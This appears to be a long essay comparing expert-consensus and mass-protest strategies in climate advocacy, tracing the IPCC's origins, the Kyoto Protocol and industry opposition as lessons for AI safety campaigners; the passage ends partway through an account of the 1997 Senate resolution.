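# How climate advocacy moved from expert consensus to mass protest, and whether AI safety will follow

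## Two ways to press for action on a slow danger

Climate advocates press governments and companies to cut emissions of the greenhouse gases that warm the planet, chiefly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas. Their work took shape in the late 1980s, and for about two decades it consisted mostly of scientists writing joint assessments, diplomats negotiating treaties and environmental organisations lobbying the diplomats. From about 2009 many campaigners also protested in the streets, and from 2018 they did so on a far larger scale. AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, now has both expert assessments and protest groups, so the climate record is relevant to its advocates as they choose between these approaches.

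### Why climate change is hard to act on

Carbon dioxide emissions harm everybody over decades, but the cost of cutting them falls immediately on particular people. This made climate change a difficult cause for environmental groups early on, and most of them left it alone in the early 1980s, according to Nulman's *Climate change movements in the Global North*. The Sierra Club, an American conservation group, wanted international campaigns on "clear and discrete" problems with regulatory solutions, and climate change did not fit that description. Rafe Pomerance, among the first to bring the issue to American policymakers, left Friends of the Earth after struggling to make it a priority there.

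Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, give four reasons why ordinary politics copes badly with problems like climate change. First, time is running out, so a defeated coalition cannot count on another try. American advocates of universal health care lost in 1993 and tried again under President Obama, but climate change worsens during such a delay. Second, the people who want the problem solved also help to cause it. Third, no central authority controls all the choices that matter. Fourth, voters and officials discount the future irrationally, much as smokers keep smoking despite knowing the risks.

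Climate action also faces organised opposition from those who stand to lose by it. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, points out that the costs fall very heavily on fossil-fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby to block the policy. The paper still treats climate change as a collective-action problem, in which each country does best by leaving others to cut emissions. Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, think scholars have relied on that model far more than the evidence warrants, and focus instead on conflict between winners and losers. In *Comment*, a published response, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) trace this argument to two predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger draw from the model: that countries respond to each other's policies in kind, and that they do nothing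 without a formal agreement to limit free riding.

The right strategy depends on why governments hold back. If they mainly fear that others will free-ride, the remedy is a well-designed treaty, written by experts and diplomats. If they hold back because coal and oil interests can punish them at home, a treaty won't remove that obstacle, and somebody has to build a domestic political force strong enough to outweigh those interests.

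### From assessment to law

Expert consensus-building means seeking policy change by getting scientists to agree on a joint assessment and governments to accept it. The causal chain runs:

research → joint assessment → acceptance by governments → treaty → national law

The climate version depends on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body founded in 1988 that assesses climate research for governments. Its member governments endorse its reports at one of three levels, which the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* defines. "Approval", used for the Summary for Policymakers, requires detailed discussion and agreement on every line. "Adoption" goes section by section, and "acceptance", the loosest level, involves neither procedure. An IPCC factsheet (2024) describes endorsement as a dialogue between the governments that will use a report and the scientists who write it.

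De Pryck argues in *Governmental Approval* that approval makes states active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of its content. A minister whose own delegation agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it at the next negotiation. *The Politics of Approval* traces the wording into ministers' speeches, media coverage and UN reports, and from there into negotiation and policymaking. The drawback is that a government can argue over a sentence it dislikes before anyone else reads it.

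The process can fail early, when a government asks for more research before it will negotiate. Nulman notes that the United States took this position in 1989 and changed it under pressure from other countries. But the process is most likely to fail between a government's acceptance of the science and a treaty. The IPCC describes its assessments as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, so a government can agree to every line of a summary without committing to any emissions cuts. Levin and colleagues wrote in 2012 that decision makers generally agreed warming should stay below 2°C, but the negotiations to follow the 1997 Kyoto Protocol had produced no legally binding commitments to achieve this. A treaty must then be put into national law, which gives organised groups that stand to lose from it another chance to block action.

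An insider strategy means advising, lobbying and bargaining with officials, legislators and companies, with little public pressure. It overlaps with consensus-building, since an insider often has little to offer except expertise. During the talks that led to the climate convention of 1992, delegates sought out environmental groups because the science was complicated, though the groups' formal role was only symbolic. *Climate activism and its effects* (Fisher and Nasrin, 2020) reviews the evidence on lobbying and finds some reason for optimism. One study of the US Congress found that more environmental laws passed when there were more environmental lobbying organisations. Another found that fossil-fuel and transport companies, utilities and their trade associations spent far more on climate lobbying than environmental organisations did. Insiders are therefore weakest on the bills that matter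 most to those who would lose from them.

### From the street to law

Mass protest covers marches, strikes and other public action whose force comes from the number of people who take part. The chain is different:

numbers or disruption → media coverage → public concern → electoral or political cost → law

Giving Green's *Activism*, a literature review written to guide recommendations of activist organisations, describes activism as mobilising people who are not political insiders to draw public attention to a demand, usually through media coverage. A march needs a large crowd to get coverage, but twenty people can get it by blocking a road, which is why small groups so often turn to civil disobedience, meaning open, non-violent law-breaking for a political end, with arrest accepted. This definition follows the philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*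 gives his account as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies. The entry's 2007 edition also includes the willingness to accept the legal consequences, as a sign of fidelity to the rule of law.

Getting coverage is easier than raising public concern. According to Brookings' *How does activism affect the climate debate?* (2024), activists measure an action's success by the attention it gets, and disruptive stunts have never been popular with the general public but do not put off people who already sympathise. They may put off others. The Psychologist reports an online study of 140 Americans, published in 2013, whose participants saw environmental activists as eccentric and militant and did not want to associate with them. The sample was small and participants were judging activists in general, so the study cannot establish how a particular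 march affects opinion, but it does show how coverage might fail to produce concern.

The evidence that activism changes policy is weaker than the evidence that it changes public opinion. *The Impacts of Climate Activism* (Thomas Walters, Scheuch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies and found strong evidence that activism moves public opinion and media coverage in a pro-climate direction, though the effect varies by context and tactic. It found moderate evidence that activism affects what politicians talk about and how people vote, and only suggestive evidence that it influences policy and emissions. This is partly because most of the studies looked at intermediate outcomes, according to the Commons Library's summary of the review, which has the same title. The effect of a march on a law may also be hard to isolate, because the law can pass years later and have many other causes. Still,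 these studies don't establish that protest produces legislation.

Fisher and Nasrin discuss two results that leave it unsettled whether protest leads to environmental laws or lower emissions. Research on the US Congress found that protest by constituents had no effect on the passage of environmental laws. Later work by the same team found that emissions fell in American states with more pro-environmental protest. The second finding is encouraging, but a shift toward greener politics in a state may well cause both the protests and the cuts.

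Public concern puts pressure on politicians only if people will change their vote over it. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) argues that they do, citing work by Burgess and colleagues in which views on climate change very strongly predicted how Americans voted in 2020. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Polarisation, in which people's views on an issue come to follow their party allegiance, could also explain the result, because climate opinion would then predict votes even if nobody voted because of the climate. The pattern was especially strong among independents, which somewhat supports the fund's reading.

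### Friends lost and enemies made

Protest also affects people who don't take part, including moderate groups on the same side. The radical flank effect is the rise or fall in support for moderate groups caused by the actions of radical ones. Moderates have long feared losing support this way. At the UN climate conference in The Hague in 2000, activists stormed a closed session and a protester put a cream pie in the face of a lead American negotiator. WWF and Greenpeace International, which were inside working on the wording of documents, kept their distance, according to Nulman. More recent evidence suggests that radical protest can increase support instead. The Climate Emergency Fund cites polling by Ostarek and colleagues (2024), taken just before and after a wave of disruptive protest in Britain, as a case in which support for climate organisations rose.

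Backlash here means the laws, prosecutions, counter-campaigns or loss of support that a campaign provokes, though writers use the word for different things. Environmental Health News' *Climate protests may shape politics more than you think* reports that protests shift opinion and coverage "without triggering backlash". But a parliament can raise the penalties for blocking a road even when opinion holds steady. Fisher and Nasrin cite research on electoral backlash against climate policies, a kind of backlash that the insider strategy can provoke as easily as protest can.

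### How to tell whether a campaign worked

Five yardsticks fit both strategies.

Agenda means whether politicians and the press take up the issue. Opinion means whether more people want action, and how strongly. Law means binding rules, whose durability matters as much as their ambition. Levin and colleagues argue against one-shot "big bang" policies, which tend either to lack support or to cause a shock that derails them. They favour measures that are hard to reverse, gain supporters and cover more people over time. Cutting emissions is the goal, but cuts are the hardest result to credit to anyone, since nearly all activism affects emissions indirectly, through governments and companies. The last yardstick is what the campaign provoked, such as new police powers or a rival lobby.

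A campaign can succeed on one of these and fail on another. In 2019 the British government declared a climate emergency under pressure from the school strikes and the civil disobedience group Extinction Rebellion. This was a clear success in setting the agenda, but the government did not meet the group's demands.

### The two strategies in time

The timeline puts the two kinds of work next to each other.

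| Date | Assessment, treaty and lobbying | Protest |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1987 | Governments agree the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a precedent for climate treaties | |
| 1988 | Two UN bodies set up the IPCC | |
| 1989 | Sixty-three groups from 22 countries form the Climate Action Network to coordinate lobbying | |
| 1992 | Governments sign the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) in Rio de Janeiro | |
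| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol sets emissions targets for industrialised countries | A network of 225 organisations arranges demonstrations and workshops around the talks |
| 2002 | UN climate conference in Delhi proposes no new cuts | More than 5,000 people march there for "climate justice", a fair division of the burden between rich and poor |
| 2006–2012 | Britain passes its Climate Change Act (2008) | Climate Camps target coal plants, airports and banks |
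| 2009 | Copenhagen conference ends with a non-binding accord | Between 60,000 and 100,000 people demonstrate outside |
| 2015 | Governments reach the Paris Agreement | Emergency rules ban marches; activists lay out more than 20,000 shoes instead |
| 2018 | IPCC reports on 1.5°C of warming | Greta Thunberg starts her school strike; Extinction Rebellion forms |
| 2019 | UN holds a Climate Action Summit | An estimated 7.6 million people join the September strikes |
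| 2020–2021 | IPCC begins its sixth assessment report's release (2021) | The pandemic pushes much activism online |
| 2023 | Dubai conference agrees to move away from fossil fuels | |
| 2023–2026 | Expert reports on AI safety appear | Campaigners protest over AI |

Expert work continued alongside the protests. Between 20,000 and 30,000 observers from non-governmental organisations took part in the Copenhagen conference while crowds demonstrated outside, and the IPCC kept publishing through the years of the school strikes. The turn to protest also began before 2018. *Protests and Policies* (Corry and Reiner, 2020) dates a "first wave" of climate direct action to roughly 2006–2012, when the Climate Camps spread from Britain to Australia, the United States and the rest of Europe.

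The people in those camps had not given up on expertise either. Corry and Reiner ran workshops at several of them between 2009 and 2011, using carbon capture and storage (trapping carbon dioxide at a power station and burying it) as a test subject, and gave the same questionnaires to Green Party members at party conferences. The activists knew at least as much about climate policy as the party members, and those who wanted radical change tended to be better informed. This shows that the same person could read the expert assessments and still join a sit-down protest at a coal plant. It is weak evidence about the average marcher, though, because people who give up part of a protest camp to discuss carbon storage are unlikely to be typical campers.

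## Building a scientific consensus that governments would accept, 1985 to 1995

Climate scientists had met under UN auspices for years before diplomats had to take notice. The First World Climate Conference in 1979 and an expert meeting in Villach, Austria, in 1980 both ended with requests for more research. Another meeting in Villach, in October 1985, brought together 89 scientists from 29 countries. Its hosts were the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental body. This time the scientists told governments to allow for future warming in their policies, and asked the three hosts to consider a global convention if one proved necessary.

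The science had barely changed in between. Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared the Villach findings with earlier assessments and found much the same numbers. The conference expected a doubling of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, to warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, the same range an American panel had given in 1979. The scientists at Villach did pay more attention to other greenhouse gases, such as methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Counting these brought the equivalent of a doubling forward to about 2030, within many participants' lifetimes. But the US National Research Council had included the other gases in its 1983 report and still advised "caution not panic". Thomas Malone, an American scientist who had urged the same caution in testimony to Congress in 1984, said at Villach that he had changed his mind and that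 it was time to start framing a convention.

Franz attributes the bolder advice to who attended and to a recent treaty on the ozone layer. The participants came in a personal capacity, and the organisers asked them to set aside national policy. Many were biologists and engineers with practical problems to solve. An Alberta official had asked the conference chairman, James Bruce, whether bailing out drought-stricken farms was throwing good money after bad. Governments had agreed the ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention, that March, and it made another treaty on the atmosphere look possible.

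The new consensus at Villach was mostly about what to do. This left it open to challenge, since scientists have no special authority on how much risk a society should accept. The climatologist Stephen Schneider made this point to the US Senate in 1988, when he called the decision to act a value judgement. A government that disliked the advice could also object that it had never asked for it.

### From Villach to Toronto

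The three hosts followed up in July 1986 by creating the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, with two members from each organisation. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997), a history based partly on interviews with participants, describes the group as badly designed. It had no duty to report to any government and no defined range of issues. One member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle".

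Another member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from an American foundation for two workshops in 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy. The participants wanted a measurable limit to guide policy, and proposed that warming should not exceed 0.1°C per decade. They based this mainly on how fast ecosystems can adapt, including how quickly tree species can migrate. They calculated that meeting this limit could require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to 66%. Agrawala thinks they overreached, because the evidence for a single threshold across all natural and social systems was still questionable ten years later, and scientists were not qualified to decide how much warming was "tolerable".

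The advisory group had little formal power, but people in and around it held useful positions elsewhere. Goodman advised the Brundtland Commission, a UN inquiry into environment and development, and several observers credit him with drafting the climate passages of its widely read 1987 report. Those passages drew almost entirely on Villach. Bruce was a senior official in the Canadian weather service, which offered to host a large conference on the atmosphere. Jill Jaeger, who edited the Bellagio report, wrote the background paper for that conference.

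The conference opened in Toronto on 27 June 1988 with 341 delegates from 46 countries. Only 73 were physical scientists; 118 were officials and policy or legal advisers, and 50 were environmental activists. North America was in a severe heat wave, and that month James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, had told a US Senate committee that human-caused warming was already under way. Environment Canada's *AES Organizes "Conference of Conferences"*, the hosts' own account, reports that over 200 media representatives attended. Schneider welcomed the attention but complained that most of that summer's stories contained very little science.

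The delegates warned that the consequences of changing the atmosphere could be "second only to a global nuclear war", according to the text reproduced by ACER, a Canadian educational group. They called for a global convention, a cut in carbon dioxide emissions of about 20% from 1988 levels by 2005, and a World Atmosphere Fund. A levy on fossil-fuel use in industrialised countries would have paid for part of the fund, according to a summary by the Asian Development Bank.

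That last demand became the conference's best-known result, yet nobody is sure where the number came from. Some of the people Franz interviewed thought environmental groups had imposed it on the meeting. Others credited the working group on energy, which estimated that better efficiency could deliver a 10% cut and cleaner energy sources another 10%. A third account is that it was a compromise between the cut of about 60% in the scientific papers and the wish of some countries to do almost nothing. In Franz's view, science contributed very little to the figure, but campaigners could remember it and hold governments to it. Canada then sent the conference statement to the UN Secretary-General and announced a meeting of legal experts in Ottawa to discuss a framework convention (Fortier, 1988, *Letter dated 21 September 1988 from the Permanent Representative of Canada*).

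### Why governments wanted their own panel

Agrawala shows that the WMO's Executive Council asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change in June 1987, a year before Toronto and some months before the 1987 workshops. These dates don't fit the account of Michael Oppenheimer, who helped to organise the workshops and said that Toronto led to the IPCC, which held its first session five months after Toronto.

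The panel grew out of an argument inside the American government. After Villach, UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, wanted to repeat his success with the ozone treaty, and wrote to Secretary of State George Shultz urging the United States to act. The agencies that discussed his letter disagreed with each other:

- The Department of Energy objected to using the Villach report as grounds for a convention, because government officials had not prepared it. The department also had a climate assessment of its own, which had competed with Villach for the same scientists.
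- The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and the likely policies expensive.
- The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department supported a convention, but wanted governments involved in settling the disputed science first.

They could all accept an intergovernmental assessment because it involved official experts and postponed action while keeping a treaty possible. The United States then used its considerable influence in the WMO to get the idea adopted.

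*Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter on the panel's early history, explains that an international assessment brings together scientists from several countries, whereas the members of an intergovernmental one are states. As an intergovernmental body, the panel involved governments more closely than any earlier environmental assessment on this scale.

One interpretation is that governments took control of the scientists. The same chapter cites research suggesting that Washington wanted more control over any discussion of cutting emissions. The United States chaired the IPCC's working group on policy responses, and reportedly used the position to present its domestic efforts as effective and further action as not urgent. The WMO and the United States also reportedly wanted to stop Tolba from dominating climate policy as he had dominated ozone policy.

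The other interpretation is that governments became committed to the findings. Agrawala argues that they did not sign a framework convention after Villach because climate had no coalition of influential governments behind it, whereas ozone and acid rain each had one before negotiations began. He considers the science at least as strong as it had been for ozone and probably much stronger than it had been for acid rain. Most of the experts at Villach came from rich countries and represented nobody. When Schneider doubted that another assessment was worth the effort, Bolin replied that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD, the club of rich industrial states, attended the first IPCC session in 1988, but 98 were taking part by 1995.

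Control explains much of why the United States proposed the panel, but commitment better fits the record of what happened next. Although the White House had hoped to buy time, it signed a climate convention within four years. No single government managed to run the panel, either. Agrawala suggests that its sponsors' interests differed so much that they had to settle for a respected independent chairman, Bolin, whose presence attracted other good scientists.

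### How the panel makes a report

For its first assessment the IPCC had no formal rules on peer review. The scientists assessing the physical climate organised something like a journal review, while the group on policy responses, staffed largely by lawyers and negotiators, had no review requirement for its chapters at all. Governments reviewed the summaries in every case. As treaty talks approached, the findings came under closer scrutiny, and in 1993 the panel adopted common rules for all its working groups. Under the procedures as the IPCC (2013) later amended them, a report goes through these steps:

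1. Experts hold a scoping meeting to sketch the report, and member governments approve the outline. A government can try to keep an awkward topic out at this stage, before anyone has written a word.
2. Governments and international organisations nominate authors, and the leaders of each working group choose the writing teams. The 1993 rules required at least one lead author from a developing country for every chapter.
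3. The authors assess published research and write a first draft, which outside experts review. An older edition of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* allowed eight weeks for this, and never less than six.
4. Governments and experts review a second draft. The IPCC (2024) assigns two to four review editors to each chapter, who take no part in drafting but check that the authors give comments proper consideration and treat genuine controversies fairly.
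5. Governments comment on the draft Summary for Policymakers, then meet to approve it line by line.
6. Governments accept the full chapters without debating each line. The authors may afterwards make only minor editorial changes and those that the IPCC considers necessary to keep a chapter consistent with the approved summary.

In the last step, authors may have to edit a scientific chapter to match a text that diplomats have negotiated. Only narrow changes are permitted, and the authors must list them in writing.

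The reviews involve far more people than a journal's. In 1995 the working group on impacts used 700 expert reviewers from 58 countries, and 20 to 60 of them read each chapter. Agrawala still found weaknesses. American industry lobbyists submitted identical comments through several channels, which made a minority opinion look more common than it was. Reviewers who agreed with a conclusion rarely said so, so a few critics could get it changed. And the authors had the final say on most comments. In one chapter of the second assessment, economists valued a life in a rich country at $1.5 million and one in a developing country at $150,000. In July 1995 governments refused to approve the report of the working group responsible for that chapter, the first time this had happened. The panel was then discussing editorial boards to supervise authors more closely, a job that review editors now largely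 do.

This work adds to the sense of ownership De Pryck describes, since governments nominate authors and comment on drafts long before they approve a summary. Line-by-line approval also gives countries, especially poorer ones, their one public chance to ask whether the authors considered their experts' comments. The process is exhausting, though. A British diplomat who attended the 1990 session in Sundsvall, Sweden, where governments approved the first assessment, recalled that it ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates gathered on the podium shouting at each other.

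The process is also slow. Writing and reviewing took 18 months to two years in the 1990s, and negotiators could not always wait. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, who chaired the UN's climate negotiating committee, complained in 1994 that the panel had told him it had its own programme of work and could not deliver reports on request. An IPCC workshop on the convention's objective had slipped from April to October, but he needed the results in August. The panel responded with shorter technical papers, which took about six months and drew on text that governments had already approved.

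The IPCC's refusal to recommend policies is another drawback. Its managers considered this the only way to protect its scientific credibility, while critics thought it made the panel less useful. The line between assessing science and recommending policy was less clear in the panel's first two years, because the UN General Assembly had also asked it to suggest what a convention should contain. The working group on policy responses became a place for preliminary negotiations. According to *Origin and Design*, this group may have protected the scientists by giving diplomats somewhere else to argue.

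### What followed from the first two assessments

The IPCC finished its first assessment in 1990. Its most influential sentence came from the working group on science, which concluded that if emissions continued as usual, the planet would warm faster over the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. The summaries on impacts and on policy responses had much less effect because the uncertainties were larger and their authors agreed on less.

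Toronto's 20% target stalled once governments took over. In November 1989 ministers from more than 70 countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. In the White House's *Statement on the Ministerial Conference on Atmospheric Pollution and Climate Change* (1989), the United States agreed that industrialised nations should stabilise carbon dioxide emissions "as soon as possible" and that it was timely to "investigate" numerical targets. The ministers passed the question of whether a 20% cut was feasible to the IPCC's working group on policy responses, which the United States chaired. The IPCC (1990) listed the question as "unfinished business" in its summary.

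At the Second World Climate Conference in late 1990, there was much more agreement on the science than on policy. The *Conference Statement* endorsed the IPCC's scientific conclusions as the international consensus. The conference's declaration recognised the need to stabilise emissions but gave no amounts or dates, according to the Asian Development Bank's *Second World Climate Conference Final Conference Statement*.

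Formal negotiations then moved from the IPCC to a separate committee, which the UN General Assembly created in 1990 under pressure from Brazil, Mexico and other countries. Brazil and Mexico distrusted a panel in which developing countries had played a small part, and they saw climate change as a development issue as well as a technical one. Governments signed the resulting UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Its stated objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference" with the climate. Hecht and Tirpak (1995) describe a more immediate goal for industrialised countries, which was to return emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the century. The convention did not legally bind them to meet it.

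Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations, told Agrawala that there would "definitely not" have been a convention without the IPCC. He thought taking part in the panel had taught many officials about the problem and made them readier to negotiate. Agrawala gives his view weight because Ripert was not a scientist with a stake in the panel, but Ripert had earlier chaired the IPCC's committee on developing countries, so he was not entirely an outsider. The timing partly supports him. Without a body that included governments, negotiators would have had no agreed findings to start from. But the panel could not make governments willing to accept emission limits, and the United States in particular was unwilling.

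The convention did create steady work for the panel. Countries now had to report their emissions by comparable methods, which the IPCC had already begun developing with the OECD. Developed countries adopted these methods for their official reports. This work got far less attention than the 20% target, but no government can be held to a limit on its emissions without an agreed way to count them.

In 1995 the IPCC completed its second assessment, in which the working group on science went further than before and concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. Environmental groups cited the finding at once, as did Timothy Wirth, the chief American negotiator, who said it was time to "put the science behind us" and commit to a legally binding treaty. Fossil-fuel lobbyists attacked the report and its authors.

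### Whether consensus understates the risk

Critics charge that a text every government must accept will understate the danger. They have good reason to suspect this, because any government can hold up a sentence, and oil producers used the approval sessions to press for more emphasis on uncertainty. Agrawala found that the summaries often included only what everyone could agree to, in carefully hedged language, and that they were vaguer than the statements from Villach and Toronto. Peer review can also lead to understatement when reviewers who are satisfied with a draft don't comment.

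The main warming estimate gives less support to the charge that governments diluted the science. Independent scientists at Villach put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 4.5°C, and Franz cites a history in which that range remained the consensus through the IPCC's work of 1994. The IPCC eventually went further than Villach on whether people had already warmed the planet. Scientists at Villach said only that the observed warming was consistent with the rise in greenhouse gases. Ten more years of research explain much of the difference, but governments still accepted the stronger statement. Government pressure also runs in both directions, since small island states push for tougher wording.

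Some of the boldness of the earlier meetings had little to do with science. The Bellagio limit rested on a judgement about what societies should tolerate. At Toronto, the delegates asked for less than a third of the cut that the 1987 workshops had calculated might be necessary, even though no government had a veto over the text, perhaps because they wanted the target to sound achievable.

On this evidence, government approval affected the wording of the summaries, and what the panel would say about policy, more than it affected the central estimates. The estimates may still have been too low, because independent scientists may also have been too cautious, and comparing the two groups would not reveal that. The climate researcher William Kellogg wrote in 1987 that scientists are trained not to jump to conclusions, and that the complexity of the climate makes them even more hesitant. Agrawala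 proposed letting a large majority of governments approve a summary, so that one or two could no longer block it, but this would not correct for scientists' own caution in the first draft.

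## The Kyoto Protocol and the organised opposition to it, 1995 to 2005

The climate convention of 1992 set no binding limits on emissions. At their first yearly conference, in Berlin in April 1995, its members judged the convention inadequate and agreed to negotiate something stronger by the end of 1997. Under this decision, the Berlin Mandate, industrialised countries would accept numerical limits for set periods and developing countries would accept no new commitments. Governments also agreed to consider a proposal by small island states for a 20% cut by 2005, according to the India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996). Campaigners had been quoting nearly the same target since Toronto.

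The India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* gives the developing countries' reasons for refusing limits on emissions. They held rich countries historically responsible for the problem, put their own development and ending poverty first, and had less money to pay for cuts. There would probably have been no mandate without an exemption for developing countries, but the exemption also gave American opponents their most effective argument.

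### How the treaty worked

Governments adopted the protocol in Kyoto on 11 December 1997. The treaty (United Nations, 1997) committed industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions of six greenhouse gases to an average of at least 5% below 1990 levels over the period 2008 to 2012. Each country had its own limit, and these limits varied considerably.

| Limit, as a percentage of 1990 emissions | Countries |
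|---|---|
| 92 | The European Community and its members, Switzerland, much of eastern Europe |
| 93 | United States |
| 94 | Japan, Canada, Poland, Hungary |
| 100 | Russia, Ukraine, New Zealand |
| 101 | Norway |
| 108 | Australia |
| 110 | Iceland |

A country's allowance for the whole period was:

limit × 1990 emissions × 5

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a limit of 92% could therefore emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. It could exceed 92 million tonnes in a year with a cold winter and emit less later to compensate, and it could carry any unused allowance into the next period.

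Countries had several ways to meet their limits without cutting emissions as much at home. A group of countries could pool their limits, as the European Community did. Planting forests counted as a reduction. Industrialised countries could also trade allowances, so a country where cuts were expensive could pay for cheaper cuts elsewhere without changing the total. According to *Passive Revolution on the World Stage* (Docena, 2017), a sociology dissertation on the talks, President Clinton made trading a condition of accepting a binding treaty.

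Emissions trading had a flaw from the beginning. The protocol allowed Russia and Ukraine to emit as much as they had in 1990, but their industries had shrunk drastically since the Soviet Union collapsed. They could sell their unused allowances, which critics called "hot air", without making any new cuts, and the countries that bought them could then emit more.

The Clean Development Mechanism extended the idea to developing countries. A company could pay for a project there, such as a wind farm, and a rich country could count the certified emission cuts towards its limit. The treaty required these cuts to be additional to any that would have happened anyway. This was hard to check, because an auditor had to estimate what emissions would have been without the project, and both buyer and seller benefited from a high estimate. A small share of the proceeds went towards helping vulnerable countries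 adapt to climate change.

The protocol's enforcement was weak. Binding penalties required an amendment, which would bind only the countries that accepted it. A country could also leave after three years by giving a year's notice, and Canada gave notice in 2011.

The treaty would take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%, so the treaty could still take effect if one of them refused to ratify it, but not if both did.

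### Environmental groups inside the talks

Environmental organisations worked on the negotiations mostly through the Climate Action Network, the lobbying alliance they had formed in 1989. Its members agreed common positions, briefed journalists and approached delegates in the corridors. They also published a daily newsletter, *ECO*, which was useful to small delegations that could not attend several meetings at once. Lawyers from the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development in London advised the small island states, whose proposal for a 20% cut was also the network's main demand.

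This was an almost purely insider strategy, and it relied on expertise. Betsill (2008), in *Environmental NGOs and the Kyoto Protocol Negotiations*, concluded that the groups had moderate influence, affecting what negotiators discussed and how some governments behaved but having little effect on the final text. They had asked for a 20% emissions cut by 2005, but the treaty set a target of about 5% with a deadline several years later. Many also opposed generous trading rules and credit for forests, both of which the treaty included. They were divided on trading, since the Environmental Defense Fund, a large American group, had promoted market approaches for years.

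A binding treaty was still much more than the convention had delivered, and campaigners had helped keep a large emissions cut under discussion. But they had little influence over the US Senate, where two-thirds of those voting would have to approve the treaty.

### The Global Climate Coalition

American industry had organised well before anyone proposed binding limits. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs the history of the Global Climate Coalition from tax returns, congressional testimony, press reports, a trade association's archives and interviews. The National Association of Manufacturers set up the coalition in June 1989 with 16 member organisations, and it had 79 two years later. Its founders were reacting to James Hansen's Senate testimony in 1988 and to the Montreal Protocol, which had just forced chemical companies to reduce substances that damage the ozone layer. Expert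 warnings and the prospect of a treaty were enough to provoke a counter-campaign when there was hardly any climate protest.

Brulle found that electricity companies and the coal, steel and rail industries made up about 45% of the coalition's membership on average, and oil and gas about 15%, though people often describe it as an oil lobby. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' trade association, represented all the big oil companies in the coalition. Nobody outside the coalition knows who controlled it.

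By 1990 it had settled on three arguments:

- the science was too uncertain to justify limits
- limits would damage the economy
- developing countries had to accept limits too

At the Rio conference in 1992, the coalition called for developing countries to cut emissions at the same time as rich ones, knowing they would refuse. Brulle thinks the purpose was to rule out a binding treaty altogether. The coalition's argument about costs relied on studies it had commissioned. The first, in 1989, estimated that cutting emissions by 20% would raise the cost of power by 20% for industry and 15% for households. Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of the later studies, has said that much of the cost of doing nothing was deliberately left out of them.

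The coalition lobbied for a convention without binding limits and, in 1993, for an American climate plan that relied on voluntary measures, and it got both. It sent 25 people to the Berlin conference, but the resulting Berlin Mandate was its first serious defeat. Its public relations firm, E. Bruce Harrison, then planned a campaign aimed at particular congressional districts, using local business leaders and sympathetic economists.

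### The attack on the second IPCC assessment

In December 1995 the IPCC reported a discernible human influence on the climate, which contradicted the coalition's argument that the science was uncertain. The same month, the coalition's own scientific advisers told it privately that the arguments of the best-known sceptical scientists were unconvincing, but the coalition continued to use those arguments.

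Its main target was Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind the finding. Critics accused him of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons and evading peer review. They made these accusations at an IPCC presentation, in newspaper advertisements and in a *Wall Street Journal* article by the physicist Frederick Seitz. Santer had revised the chapter after governments met to approve the summary. IPCC procedure allows such revisions so that the chapter and summary agree, but changing a scientific text after a meeting of diplomats looked suspicious to people who did not know the procedure.

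Bert Bolin, the panel's chairman, answered the charges at once. Delegates at the next climate conference largely dismissed them and endorsed the assessment. An IPCC official whom Brulle quotes called the attack "totally ineffective". BP left the coalition that October, and most of the large oil and car companies followed over the next few years, under pressure from shareholders and campaigners.

Some of the companies had good information of their own. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts proved accurate, depending on the test. On average they predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, and they were as accurate as independent scientists' forecasts. An earlier study by Supran and Oreskes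 (2017) compared the company's private and public statements. About 80% of its internal documents and 83% of its peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, but only 12% of its newspaper advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone. Neither study measured whether readers believed the advertorials.

### The Senate votes 95 to 0

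In July 1996 the Clinton administration said for the first time that it would support legally binding limits. The coalition turned to the Senate and, according to its former chief executive, met members of Congress every week. It worked with Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, to gather support for a resolution on the Kyoto talks.

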